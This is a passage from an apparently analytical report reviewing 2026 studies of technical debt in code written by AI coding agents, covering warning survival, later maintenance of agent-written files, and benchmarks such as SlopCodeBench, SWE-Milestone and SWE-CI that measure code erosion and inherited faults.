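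Three members of the same group applied the method to agents that submit whole pull requests, such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, date adoption by a project's first agent-written pull request and use data up to November 2025. They separate 401 projects with no trace of an AI code editor from 117 that had used an editor like Cursor before they adopted agents. An asterisk marks effects that are significant at the 5% level:

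| Average effect of adopting agents | No AI editor | AI editor first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36.3%* | +3.1% |
| Lines added | +76.6%* | −6.3% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +17.7%* | +19.0% |
| Cognitive complexity | +34.9%* | +42.9%* |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.9% | −0.9% |

In projects without an AI editor, lines added more than tripled in the first month and were still roughly 50% to 110% above the prediction during the next six months. Complexity rose from 21% above the prediction in the first month to about 49% five months later. Unlike in the Cursor study, the extra speed lasted at least half a year. Any slowdown from the added complexity did not cancel out the speed these teams gained from the agents.

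The results for projects that already had an AI editor are weaker evidence. Their complexity was already significantly above the prediction two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused that difference. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge such early differences as a limitation. They say warnings rose in both groups, but the 19% rise in this group, which has only 73 matched projects, is not significant. The paper also uses the estimator that showed quality effects for Cursor, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement between that estimator and the other one.

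*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed these data to see whether written instructions for agents make a difference. These instructions might tell an agent to use named constants or to run a style checker before it finishes. Among projects that had not used an AI editor before adopting agents, complexity rose by 52.7% in those without any AI instructions or settings in the repository and by 26.7% in those with them. Warnings rose by 24.1% and 14.0%, respectively.

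The study can't establish that a few pages of instructions would halve the increase in complexity. Teams that write instructions may also review more carefully or use better models, and some wrote theirs only after adopting agents. The difference in complexity is only about 1.3 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest that earlier averages mix projects that have instructions with projects that don't. The Cursor results also count against a simple version of this explanation, because complexity rose by 41.6% even though every adopter had committed Cursor configuration. The researchers used that configuration to find adopters.

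### Results from other groups

Larsen and Moghaddam applied the same type of analysis to the structure of Java software. They compared 74 projects that had adopted AI agents with 77 that had not, for six months before and six months after adoption. Their tool checks for architectural smells, such as two packages that each depend on the other, so nobody can change or reuse one without the other. Many of the design problems that matter most for technical debt are more like these than like badly named variables.

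They found no statistically significant increase in smells. The number rose by 1.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8% to +11%, while the amount of code grew by 12.8%. Smells per thousand lines therefore fell by 6.7%, but the authors rightly don't call this an improvement, because the old smells remained and the projects just had more code. They suggest that agents may write complicated code inside a module while respecting the boundaries between modules. However, six months is a short time for architectural problems to appear, and the smell-detection tool failed on some of the largest projects.

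*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compared open-source projects before and after AI adoption. In one of its two samples, commits rose briefly and then declined, much as in the Cursor study. The paper found no broad decline in quality, but it measured quality by defect-related activity, test changes and automated build results, none of which would reveal code that works but is hard to change.

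Speed gains lasted longer at a software firm studied by He and colleagues. Developers' pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI and continued to rise as they used it more. The firm paid for unlimited use and pressed its engineers to use it, so they presumably abandoned it less often than open-source volunteers did. The gain was mostly in repositories created since 2022, with very little in older ones. Accumulated debt in the older code could explain the difference, as could its age, its language or the kind of work it needs.

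## How long problems introduced by AI commits survive

Liu and colleagues tracked individual warnings introduced by AI-written code. Project-wide totals, like those in the Cursor study, can't show which warnings came from such code or how long each one lasted. They collected 302,579 commits with a visible sign of AI authorship and used static-analysis tools to identify the warnings each commit introduced. Of these warnings, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project. The share is about the same for old warnings as for recent ones, which suggests that most disappear early and the rest stay. The study counts a warning as removed whenever it disappears, even if nobody repaired the code.

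### Tracing a warning to the latest version

AI tools often leave a signature in a project's history. An agent may commit under its own account, or the commit message may end with a line that names Claude as co-author. Liu and colleagues searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to March 2026 for such signatures, then searched the full history of each project where they found one. They kept projects that had at least 100 stars and contained Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. They also limited the sample to the five assistants with more than 10,000 commits each: GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. This left 6,299 projects. When they checked 100 commits by hand, the attribution was correct for all 99 that were still available. The sample misses AI code that developers committed without a signature.

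The researchers ran Pylint, ESLint and Semgrep on the files each commit changed, before and after the commit. A warning counts as introduced if it appears only in the later version, on a line that the commit changed, and as fixed if it appears only in the earlier version. Because line numbers shift as a file grows, the researchers searched for each warning in the latest version by looking for the same rule and similar surrounding code. For example, if a commit adds an unused variable on line 40, the warning survives if the variable is still unused on line 95 three months later, but not if somebody has deleted the file.

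The commits introduced 484,366 warnings, of which 89.3% were code smells, 6.0% correctness problems and 4.7% security problems. The most common smells were broad error handlers, like the `except Exception` in the seaborn patch, with 41,374 cases. Most of the correctness problems were names that the code used but never defined.

Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any warnings. The share ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, though people may use the tools for different kinds of work. Commits that introduced warnings added 17.5 on average, so a few very large commits may account for much of the total. If a project later deletes the code from one such commit, hundreds of warnings can disappear at once.

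### Quick and slow repairs

One broad error handler lasted only hours. Claude Code wrote it for ArchiveBox, a program that saves copies of web pages:

```python
try:
    with open(json_path) as f:
        data = json.load(f)
except:
    pass
```

If the file is damaged, the program continues without the data and reports nothing. According to its title, the commit that repaired this code addresses review comments from cubic-dev-ai, apparently an automated reviewer.

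A more serious fault lasted 42 days in firecrawl, a tool that collects text from websites. Devin added a call that passes on a variable named `cache`, which the function never defines. In shortened form:

```python
async def generate_llms_text(self, url, *, max_urls=None):
    response = await self.async_generate_llms_text(
        url, max_urls=max_urls, cache=cache)
```

The function fails whenever it reaches this call, so a single test that ran the call would have exposed the fault. According to its title, Devin's commit was meant to revert accidental changes to how the project handles `cache`. The maintainer eventually removed the undefined argument.

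Other faults have not been fixed. In December 2024, Devin added a web request with no time limit to crewAI's collection of tools. If the other server doesn't respond, the program may wait forever. Liu and colleagues found the request unchanged in the latest version, more than a year later. The request works as long as servers answer, so users have little reason to notice the problem.

### Why survival barely changes with age

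Liu and colleagues sorted the 464,900 warnings they could track by the time since their introduction:

| Age of the warnings | AI commits | Warnings introduced | Still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 147,979 | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 79,986 | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 56,955 | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 17,612 | 21,421 | 22.8% |

A constant removal rate, like the fixed r in the earlier model, does not fit these data. A rate fast enough to clear 79% of the warnings in the youngest group would leave about 1% or less of those aged three to six months, but 28.2% were still there. The simplest interpretation is that most warnings disappear within weeks and about a fifth to a quarter last.

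However, each row of the table covers a different group of warnings, so the table doesn't show how survival changes as the same warnings age. Survival within a single group can only fall, because the study never counts a vanished warning as surviving again. The rise from 21.3% to 28.2% must therefore come from differences in the tools, the projects or the kinds of warning, or from a few very large commits.

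Such differences could hide a slow decline in surviving warnings. Suppose that, after the first three months, later work removes a quarter of the remaining warnings every three months. To match the table, the older groups would have needed survival rates of about 38%, 34% and 54% at three months, compared with 21% for the youngest group now. Early cleanup would have had to improve greatly within a year, perhaps because agents increasingly run style checkers on their own work. Because that is possible, the table is good evidence that many warnings disappear early but weaker evidence that the rest are permanent. Checking the same warnings at several dates would show whether they are.

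The total number of surviving warnings has grown mainly because there are more AI commits, nearly half of which date from the last three months. In each age group, AI commits have left between 28 and 39 surviving warnings per 100 commits, with no steady trend, so there is no sign that each commit now leaves far more behind.

Liu and colleagues also plot the number of surviving warnings over time, which rises from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. They checked each warning only once, against the latest version of the code, so the curve appears to be a running total of the warnings that survive today, counted by the date they were introduced. A running total like this can't fall, even in periods when developers fix more warnings than they introduce.

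If part of the debt is permanent, the earlier model needs to change. The removal rate for that part is close to zero, so the total never levels off. Even without feedback, it keeps growing in proportion to the number of commits.

### Warnings that disappear without a repair

The disappearance of 79% of recent warnings is surprising, because most merged agent code stays unchanged. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracks the lines that 1,470 merged agent pull requests added to open-source projects. By the end of 2025, at least five months after the merge, later commits had changed or deleted only 28% of those lines, counting each pull request equally. Developers can sometimes clear a warning without changing the line it flags, as the librealsense maintainer did by defining the missing constant elsewhere, but this is unlikely to explain the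 gap between 79% and 28%.

A more likely explanation is that the two groups start counting at different points. Rahman and colleagues start when a project merges the code. Liu and colleagues examined each commit separately on all branches of each project, which can include work that was never merged. If an agent's first commit introduces a warning and its third commit removes it before the merge, they count the warning as debt that was later removed. The quick ArchiveBox repair was probably one of these cases, since it responded to comments on a pull request.

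Agents correct some errors too early for either method to detect. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined transcripts of the sessions in which Claude wrote an entire codebase. In 15 of 105 cases of code generation, Claude introduced an error and corrected it before committing anything. Only four of these errors were in the code under test, and the other 11 were faulty or outdated tests. This is a single project, but it shows that the problems entering commit histories are those left after an agent's first round of corrections.

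Liu and colleagues acknowledge that deleted and rewritten files also lower the survival rate in their data. Deletion does remove the debt, because nobody has to maintain code that no longer exists. But it isn't evidence that anyone found the fault, and if an agent rewrites the file with the same misunderstanding, the fault may return in a form that the matching doesn't recognize.

The researchers checked their matching program by hand on 99 warnings. Their published accuracy figures imply that 48 of the 99 were actually still present, about twice the share in the full dataset. They drew these warnings from commits they had confirmed came from AI, so very large commits may have had less influence on the sample. The program missed nine of the 48 and wrongly marked six of the other 51 as still present.

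It is unclear how to correct the overall survival rate of 22.7% for these errors. If the program misses 19% of surviving warnings and wrongly counts 12% of vanished ones as surviving across the dataset, the true rate is about 16%. If instead 13% of the warnings it marks as surviving are actually gone and 17% of those it marks as gone actually remain, the true rate is about 33%. Neither correction accounts for code that was never merged into the main version. Excluding that code would raise the rate, so 22.7% is probably too low for warnings in merged code.

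The hand check also found that 14 of the 99 warnings were false alarms, which gives the tools a precision of about 86%. Developers have no reason to repair correct code, so false alarms may be more common among surviving warnings.

A larger uncertainty comes from functional clones and design faults, which these tools mostly miss. Developers can clear many warnings by running a free tool and following its list, but finding a functional clone takes knowledge of the project. Design faults may well survive at a higher rate than unused variables, but this study can't measure that.

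### What AI commits fix

AI commits also remove warnings, including ones that people introduced. In the same dataset, they removed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a net reduction of 7,069. But they introduced more correctness problems than they fixed, and about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

The reduction in smells is only 1.6% of the number introduced, and the counting rules could easily produce a difference that small. If an agent inserts 300 lines above an old warning, the warning may move too far for the program to match it. The program then counts the warning as fixed, but doesn't count it as introduced at its new position because the agent didn't change that line. This makes AI commits look better than they are. Liu and colleagues also excluded commits that only delete code, which has the opposite effect because those commits can remove warnings but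 not add them. The safest conclusion is that the commits removed about as many smells as they added.

That balance is hard to reconcile with the 30% rise in warnings after projects adopted Cursor. The two studies used different tools and rules, and the Cursor totals include code from commits without an AI signature.

Security problems seem to be different, with 1.5 introduced for every one repaired. The counting rule that exaggerates repairs applies here too, so the true ratio could be higher. However, many of these warnings describe risks that may never materialize. The most common, with 8,677 cases, concerns file paths built from variables, which are dangerous only if an outsider can control the variable. Other warnings describe more direct risks, such as a database query that Copilot added to Microsoft's data-formulator. The query inserted a table name from the user directly into the command,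 which might have let an attacker add their own commands. It remained for several weeks before the maintainer rewrote the code.

Liu and colleagues think agents clean up simple, repetitive problems well and do worse where a repair depends on understanding the program. The numbers are consistent with this, but they could also reflect what people ask agents to fix. A developer who tells an agent to clear all style warnings will get thousands of small repairs, and few people give the same instruction for security problems.

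### Later changes to agent and human code

Liu and colleagues deliberately left out a human baseline because commits without an AI signature may also contain AI code. Their results therefore don't show whether human commits would have introduced fewer warnings or left fewer behind. Other researchers accepted that their human baseline might include some AI code and compared what later happened to AI and human code.

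*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people during the same period in the same 100 projects. It covers every later commit to these files until the end of January 2026, which gave each file at least six months. In the first month, files created by agents received about half as many commits as those created by people. The gap narrowed from the fourth month onward.

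| Later commits | Agents' files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,543 | 1,695 |
| New features | 336 | 256 |
| Bug fixes | 181 | 284 |
| Refactoring | 219 | 256 |
| Documentation | 166 | 275 |

Agents' files received 36% fewer bug fixes. This counts against the idea that projects spend the months after a merge repairing broken agent code. It isn't good evidence that the code has fewer faults, because counts of bug fixes, like counts of reverts, miss latent defects. Sawada and colleagues suggest that developers may avoid agents' files because they find them hard to understand, or that some of the files are rarely used. The two groups of files may also serve different purposes. The study excludes Codex because its commits don't identify it, and the automatic sorting of commits has a precision of only about 78%.

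*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) reports a less favorable result from a larger sample. The study tracked every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026 and classified the purpose of each later commit that changed or deleted those lines. Agent and human lines changed at similar overall rates, but corrective changes such as bug fixes, security fixes and reverts were 46% more frequent for agent lines. Agent commits also introduced more security weaknesses at merge, consistent with the imbalance Liu and colleagues found.

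The disagreement about bug fixes may come partly from the labels. Many researchers infer a commit's purpose from words in its message, but a message that starts with "fix" may not describe a defect. Rahman and colleagues cite a commit labeled as a fix that only restyled 128 lines written by Devin to pass an automated check. In their own data, corrective changes appeared 32% less frequent for agent code than for human code when simple keyword rules took priority, and 37% more frequent when language models assigned the labels. Neither difference was statistically significant.

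This shows that the direction of the result can depend on the classifier, but it doesn't refute Xia and Miller, whose classifier agreed with human labels much better than the keyword rules did. After correcting for labeling errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate that about one in four later changes repairs a defect, whether an agent or a person wrote the original code. In 618 commits they labeled by hand, repairs made up a larger share of later changes to code from developer-supervised agents than to human code (28.1% versus 21.1%), but the difference did not appear in the rest of the data.

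The survival results also depend on the method. An earlier study by the same group, *Will It Survive?* (2026), found that agent code changed less often than human code. Rahman and colleagues repeated the comparison with 88 combinations of reasonable methodological choices. Code from supervised agents, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code under nearly all of them, though the difference was often not statistically significant.

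Devin's code seems to last slightly longer than human code when every line counts equally, but not as long when every pull request counts equally. Neither difference is reliable. A single pull request contains 41.7% of Devin's lines in the sample, and later commits changed only 4.8% of that pull request's lines. Large commits could similarly skew the results of Liu and colleagues, who count a commit with 500 warnings as 500 separate cases.

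In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) registered a study that could provide a cleaner comparison. They plan to give agents bug reports and feature requests that people resolved before 2021, when AI-written code was rare, and compare the debt in the agents' and people's solutions over successive releases. They have not yet reported results.

### Who removes the problems

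Human developers make most of the later changes to agent code. Their share of commits was 83% in the study by Sawada and colleagues and 88% in the one by Rahman and colleagues. Some of these developers probably used AI tools without leaving a signature, so the agents' real share is probably larger. If commits that name an agent as co-author are counted as agent commits, the human share in the Rahman study falls to 84%.

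When an agent changes agent-written code, it is usually the same agent that wrote the code. Half of Devin's changes to its own code came within 2.8 days of the merge, and 14 of the 20 in a sample continued the original work. Half of Copilot's changes to its own code came more than 42 days after the merge, and most of the 20 examined were later maintenance. These records end in December 2025, and teams may have handed more of this work to newer agents since then.

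People do most of the removal, so the removal rate per commit could drop as agents add more commits, as in the earlier model with fixed cleanup hours. The age table doesn't show survival rising as AI commits multiplied, but most of those commits are recent, and quick removal of simple warnings could hide a growing backlog of harder ones.

Xia and Miller found that each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of changes merged without review was associated with about 6% more maintenance burden from agent code. Projects with more technical debt also tended to have a higher burden, possibly because existing debt led agents to write worse code, but this association was not statistically significant. Corrective work, including work by people, increased in months after agents had contributed a larger share of a project's code. As with DORA's surveys, none of these associations establishes a cause.

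## What happens when agents keep extending their own code

Researchers can study how old debt affects later work by having an agent build a program in stages, on top of its own earlier code. In such benchmarks published in 2026, agents' programs usually got worse as they grew. Much of the decline in test results came from old faults that remained, and there is less evidence that old debt caused new debt.

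### A search tool built in five steps

SlopCodeBench, a benchmark by Orlanski and colleagues, has 36 programming problems divided into a total of 196 steps, called checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of a problem, the agent gets a written specification and an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new specification and the folder it left behind, but has no memory of its earlier session. The agent never sees the tests, and the specifications describe only the program's external behavior, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints, so the agent has to choose the internal structure.

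In the code-search problem, the requirements arrive in this order:

1. Find exact text and simple text patterns in Python files.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files as well.
3. Match code by its structure, with placeholders such as `$X` that stand for any piece of code.
4. Select code by more detailed rules and fix it automatically.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

The first specification says to scan only files ending in `.py`, and every match in the output carries the label "python". As a hypothetical example, an agent could write this:

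```python
for path in root.rglob("*.py"):
    for match in search(path, rules):
        report(match, language="python")
```

The code is correct at the first checkpoint. The second requires support for nine more file extensions and two more languages, so the agent has to replace both mentions of Python. If it had used a table that maps file extensions to languages, it would only have to add nine entries. The third checkpoint needs a separate parser for each language, because a structural pattern has to be valid code in the language it searches. If the agent handles this with `if` branches in several functions, it will have to find all of those functions at the fifth checkpoint and add three more languages to each.

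Similarly, in one solution that Orlanski and colleagues show, a single function, `find_matches_in_file()`, had grown to 117 lines by the last checkpoint, with a branch for each kind of rule inside one loop.

### Erosion and verbosity

Besides running tests, the benchmark calculates two scores for the code at every checkpoint. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. Each function first gets a mass:

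mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one large function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, and ten small ones with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each. A new feature needs several more branches. The agent can add them to the large function, raising its complexity to 17 and its length to 121 lines, or write a separate helper with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines.

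| | Large function | Ten small functions | Helper | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12 × 10 = 120 | 10 × 3 × 4 = 120 | none | 120 / 240 = 0.50 |
| Patch the large function | 17 × 11 = 187 | 120 | none | 187 / 307 = 0.61 |
| Write a helper | 120 | 120 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 120 / 265 = 0.45 |

The helper lowers the score even though the large function is as hard to read as before. The score also jumps at the cutoff, so one edit can change it a lot in a small program. If the large function had a complexity of 10, erosion would be zero, and a single extra `if` would raise it to about 0.48.

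The second score, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or repeated:

verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code / all lines

A line that does both counts once. To find wasteful patterns, the researchers wrote 137 rules for an automatic code searcher. Their examples of verbose code include an unnecessary check like this one:

```python
if not matches:
    continue
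match_list.extend(matches)
```

The first two lines are unnecessary because adding an empty list to another list changes nothing. They are nearly harmless, but the verbosity measure counts them the same as two lines of a copied routine that somebody will later have to correct in both places.

Both kinds of decay appear in a solution that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for another problem, a command-line tool for managing computing resources. At the first checkpoint, its `main()` function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it left the reading of command-line options to `argparse`, a standard Python module. By the eighth, `main()` had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had removed `argparse` and was reading seven options by hand, each with its own pair of branches, shown here in shortened form:

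```python
if tok == "--data-dir":
    data_dir = argv[i + 1]; i += 2
elif tok.startswith("--data-dir="):
    data_dir = tok[len("--data-dir="):]; i += 1
```

An eighth option would need another pair, and changing how the program treats a missing value would require edits in seven places. The function's mass had grown about 18-fold.

When Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models on the whole benchmark, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that growth is natural because the programs were doing more, but erosion is a share, so it doesn't have to rise with program size. The increase in verbosity came almost entirely from duplicate code, which grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%.

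### Faults that carry over to later checkpoints

GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). No model passed every checkpoint of any problem. From the second checkpoint on, the tests include all those from earlier checkpoints. If only the tests for the newest requirements count, GPT-5.5 passed 55 checkpoints (28.1%).

In 26 of the 55 cases where GPT-5.5 met all the new requirements, the program still failed at least one older test. The new work may have broken something that used to function, or the agent may never have found an older fault. The scores do not separate the two, but the second is likely because the agent cannot see the tests. Suppose an agent misses one unusual case at the first of five checkpoints and does everything else perfectly. It passes four of the five checkpoints on the new requirements but none on the full set of tests, because the original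 fault counts against it each time, even though the agent has added no new ones.

The gap is therefore mainly evidence of a low removal rate, but it also shows how soon a fault appears. GPT-5.5 passed all tests for at least one checkpoint in 18 of the 36 problems, and it averaged only 1.6 fully correct checkpoints across those 18 (29 in total).

Inherited faults are still not the main reason for the low scores. GPT-5.5 failed at least one test of the new requirements at 141 of the 196 checkpoints. It passed the core tests, which cover behavior that the specification states or shows, at 66.8% of checkpoints, so many of these failures must have been on the remaining tests, which cover error messages and unusual cases that the agent has to work out for itself. With a standard this strict, 14.8% is a poor estimate of how often an agent's program would be useful.

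Averaged over all models, the share of checkpoints passing the core tests also fell, from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, and the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold. Bad structure could explain this by making later work harder, but so could harder requirements or more code for the agents to read. SlopCodeBench has no comparison with an agent that receives a clean program halfway through, because the researchers wanted every agent to build on its own earlier decisions.

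They did check whether a program's condition at one checkpoint predicts the outcome at the next. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one:

| Measured at one checkpoint | Correlation with the next pass rate | Correlation with the next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of duplicate code | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
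| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the next step will succeed, and changing the complexity cutoff or the weight of function length made little difference to that result. Program length predicts both failure and cost better, although longer programs may also belong to harder problems. The benchmark is good evidence that agents' code becomes more tangled, but the tangling had little visible effect on their success over three to eight checkpoints. The effect may be larger in programs that grow for years.

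### Agent programs and human projects

To see whether human-written code decays the same way, the researchers scored 473 Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each project's history.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rose | 77% of runs | 53% of projects |
| Verbosity rose | 75.5% of runs | 68% of projects |
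| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

The 53% figure for human projects is 103 of 196 projects, not of all 473, and the 68% figure is 256 of 378. Verbosity rose in most human projects too, nearly as often as in the agents' programs. The two groups differ more clearly in the level of both scores and in how much the scores rose per step.

That rate depends a lot on what counts as a step. An agent's step is a major new feature in a small program, while a human project's step is the interval between two sampled commits, which may be months apart. The agents' problems average 5.4 checkpoints, so at the rates in the table, erosion would rise by about 0.12 and verbosity by 0.06 over a whole problem. The human projects average about 29 sampled commits, so erosion would rise by about 0.15 and verbosity by 0.06 over the sampled history. The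 total decay looks similar, though this is only a rough check because the human rates are medians. It could still be bad news about agents, because they typically spent 6 to 15 minutes on each checkpoint and so reached that level of decay in an hour or two, much faster than the human projects.

The difference in level is harder to explain away. Human repositories have had time to mature, and the sample includes only projects that somebody kept working on. But the high standards of famous projects don't account for the gap, because projects with fewer than 100 stars, mostly hobby work, had an average erosion of 0.33, about the same as the 0.37 of the most popular ones. The comparison does favor human code in one respect, because the researchers based many of their rules for wasteful patterns on habits they had seen in agents' code, and people may waste lines in ways that no rule covers. The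 fairest test would have human programmers build the same 36 programs from the same specifications, but SlopCodeBench didn't include a human group.

### Prompts and newer models

In the main runs, the agents received very short instructions to write a program that fully meets the specification, with the added line "That is all you need to do." An agent that stops to restructure old code is arguably ignoring this instruction. The benchmark also reserves no checkpoint for cleanup, whereas a development team can schedule time for it.

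Orlanski and colleagues tested two longer prompts on three OpenAI models. One, called "anti-slop", lists things to avoid, such as oversized functions, deep nesting and needless error handling. The other, "plan-first", asks the agent to plan before coding and to refactor at the end of each checkpoint.

| | Erosion: basic | Erosion: anti-slop | Erosion: plan-first | Passed: basic | Passed: anti-slop | Passed: plan-first |
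|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |

The anti-slop prompt reduced erosion so much that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored below the human average of 0.34, so the claim that agent code is twice as eroded as human code applies to agents that weren't asked for good structure. The same prompt cut verbosity by 28–36%, bringing it close to the human level.

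The prompts did much less to slow the decline itself, and quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The only exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code was better at the end of the problems than at the start. This suggests that decay isn't inevitable even without a cleanup step, though one model in one set of runs is thin evidence. The anti-slop prompt may also have discouraged repairs to old code, because at every checkpoint after the first it included an instruction to focus only on adding the new features.

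Better structure did not make the programs more correct. The share of checkpoints passed fell or stayed the same in all six comparisons, and costs rose by 12.1% on average. Most of the drops were only a few checkpoints, and chance could explain them because each combination of model and prompt was run only once. The largest drop, from 29 checkpoints to 16 for GPT-5.5, is less likely to be chance. A team would have to decide whether cleaner code is worth more failures now. Erosion correlates only weakly with the next result, so the team has little reason to expect cleaner code to reduce failures soon.

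Newer models do not reliably write less eroded code. Erosion fell between OpenAI's models, from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5. It rose slightly between Anthropic's, from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7, and between Kimi's, from 0.72 to 0.76. OpenAI's improvement suggests that training can reduce erosion, but evidently a model can get better at coding in general without writing less eroded code.

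The benchmark has no published results for the strongest current models. In October 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page was GPT-5.5, which ranked first with 14.29%. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, lists GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on its leaderboards for other coding tests. GPT-5.5's score on the page is one checkpoint lower than in the paper. Verbosity scores differ more, with Opus 4.5 at 0.30 on the page and 0.43 in the paper. The page also lists 205 rules for wasteful patterns, up from 137, so verbosity scores are comparable only within one version of the benchmark.

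### The same tasks on clean code

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), originally called EvoClaw, centers on a comparison that SlopCodeBench lacks. It gives agents the same tasks in two ways. In the continuous version, an agent works through a series of tasks on one codebase and keeps its own earlier changes. In the independent version, it starts every task from the human developers' code. If the tasks were only getting harder, performance would fall equally in both versions.

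The benchmark contains 98 tasks, called milestones, from the histories of seven open-source projects in five programming languages. A milestone groups the commits that delivered one piece of functionality. An agent receives a milestone only after it has finished any others that milestone depends on.

Agents scored over 80% on independent tasks. On continuous ones, the best result was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. In scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 93.2% to 21.1%. Orlanski and colleagues describe the overall drop as a fall in pass rates, but the figures are a combined score. Its two parts are:

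recall = new tests that now pass / new tests that should pass

precision = (new tests that now pass + 1) / (new tests that now pass + old tests broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either part is low. A milestone averages about 17 new tests and 6,200 old ones. Suppose an agent passes all 17 new tests but breaks 100 old ones, or 1.6% of them. Its recall is 100%, its precision is 18/118, or 15%, and its score is 26%. One careless change to widely used code can break that many tests. Agents fully completed far fewer milestones than the scores might suggest. In the continuous version, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest completion rate, at 13.37%.

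The way precision counts old faults may also exaggerate how much early faults lead to new ones. An old test that breaks at the third milestone and stays broken seems to count against every later milestone, like the missed case in SlopCodeBench. The independent version clears such faults at each milestone. A large part of the drop from 80% to 38% could therefore come from faults that persist, even if the agent's new work were as good as ever.

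Recall is better evidence on that question because it covers only new requirements. Since precision can't exceed 100%, an average score above 80% requires an average recall of at least 67%. Opus 4.6 had a recall of 55–56% when working on its own code. If its independent score was above 80%, as the paper reports for the leading models, it met fewer new requirements on its own code than on the developers', which is a real effect of inherited code on later work. A few serious bugs may explain this effect, because some faults kept later tests from running at all. The agents' code may also have worked but been organized in a way that didn't fit tests written for the human version.

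Deng and colleagues describe a snowball effect in which errors accumulate faster than agents can fix them. They followed each test that Opus 4.6 broke until the agent repaired it or the run ended. Failures inherited from earlier milestones and tests that could no longer run made up a growing share of the problems in later stages. This fits very well with agents being slow to fix errors, but it is weaker evidence that existing errors cause new ones, since an inherited failure is an old fault appearing again.

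For the stronger models, the total number of new requirements met rose in nearly a straight line across a run, so late milestones added about as much as early ones. This trend in recall does not suggest that old faults led to new ones at an increasing rate. The agents could still build new features but failed to keep old ones working. This agrees with Pan and colleagues, who found that agents' disadvantage on their own code disappeared where that code passed all earlier tests.

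Inherited code even saved effort for a while. In the first half of a run, after an initial period of exploration, agents needed up to about 17% fewer turns than on the same milestones in the independent version, because they already knew the codebase. Unlike the agents in SlopCodeBench, they kept their working memory between tasks. The advantage later disappeared as they spent more time debugging. Agents that read more code before editing tended to score higher, and those that repeatedly changed the same files without running tests did worst.

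These results come from models released by early 2026 and from seven projects chosen because they had many connected changes. In a codebase with more independent parts, a broken function would have fewer ways to disrupt later work.

### Reporting broken tests back to the agent

The hidden tests in SlopCodeBench may make fault removal look slower than it would be on a well-run project, because a fault that nobody reports is hard to remove. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that does tell agents about failures. It has 100 tasks from 68 Python repositories. Each task uses two versions of a project, an average of 233 days and 71 commits apart, and gives agents up to 20 rounds to make the old version pass the new version's tests.

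Two agents, an architect and a programmer, share the work. At the start of each round, the architect reads the list of failing tests and writes up to five requirements in plain language. The programmer then changes the code. If the programmer breaks something, the failing test appears in the architect's list in the next round. Orlanski and colleagues object that requirements based on tests give away part of the design, and that human developers had already laid the foundations. But for the question of removal, the arrangement is closer to how a project with automated tests operates.

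Agents still often broke working code. Chen and colleagues measure the share of tasks in which no passing test began to fail in any round. Most of the 20 models scored below 25%, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded 50%. The measure is strict because one break in 20 rounds fails the whole task. A model that breaks nothing in 93% of its rounds would complete all 20 cleanly only 23% of the time. The programmer was also not allowed to run the tests before submitting its work, as most developers would.

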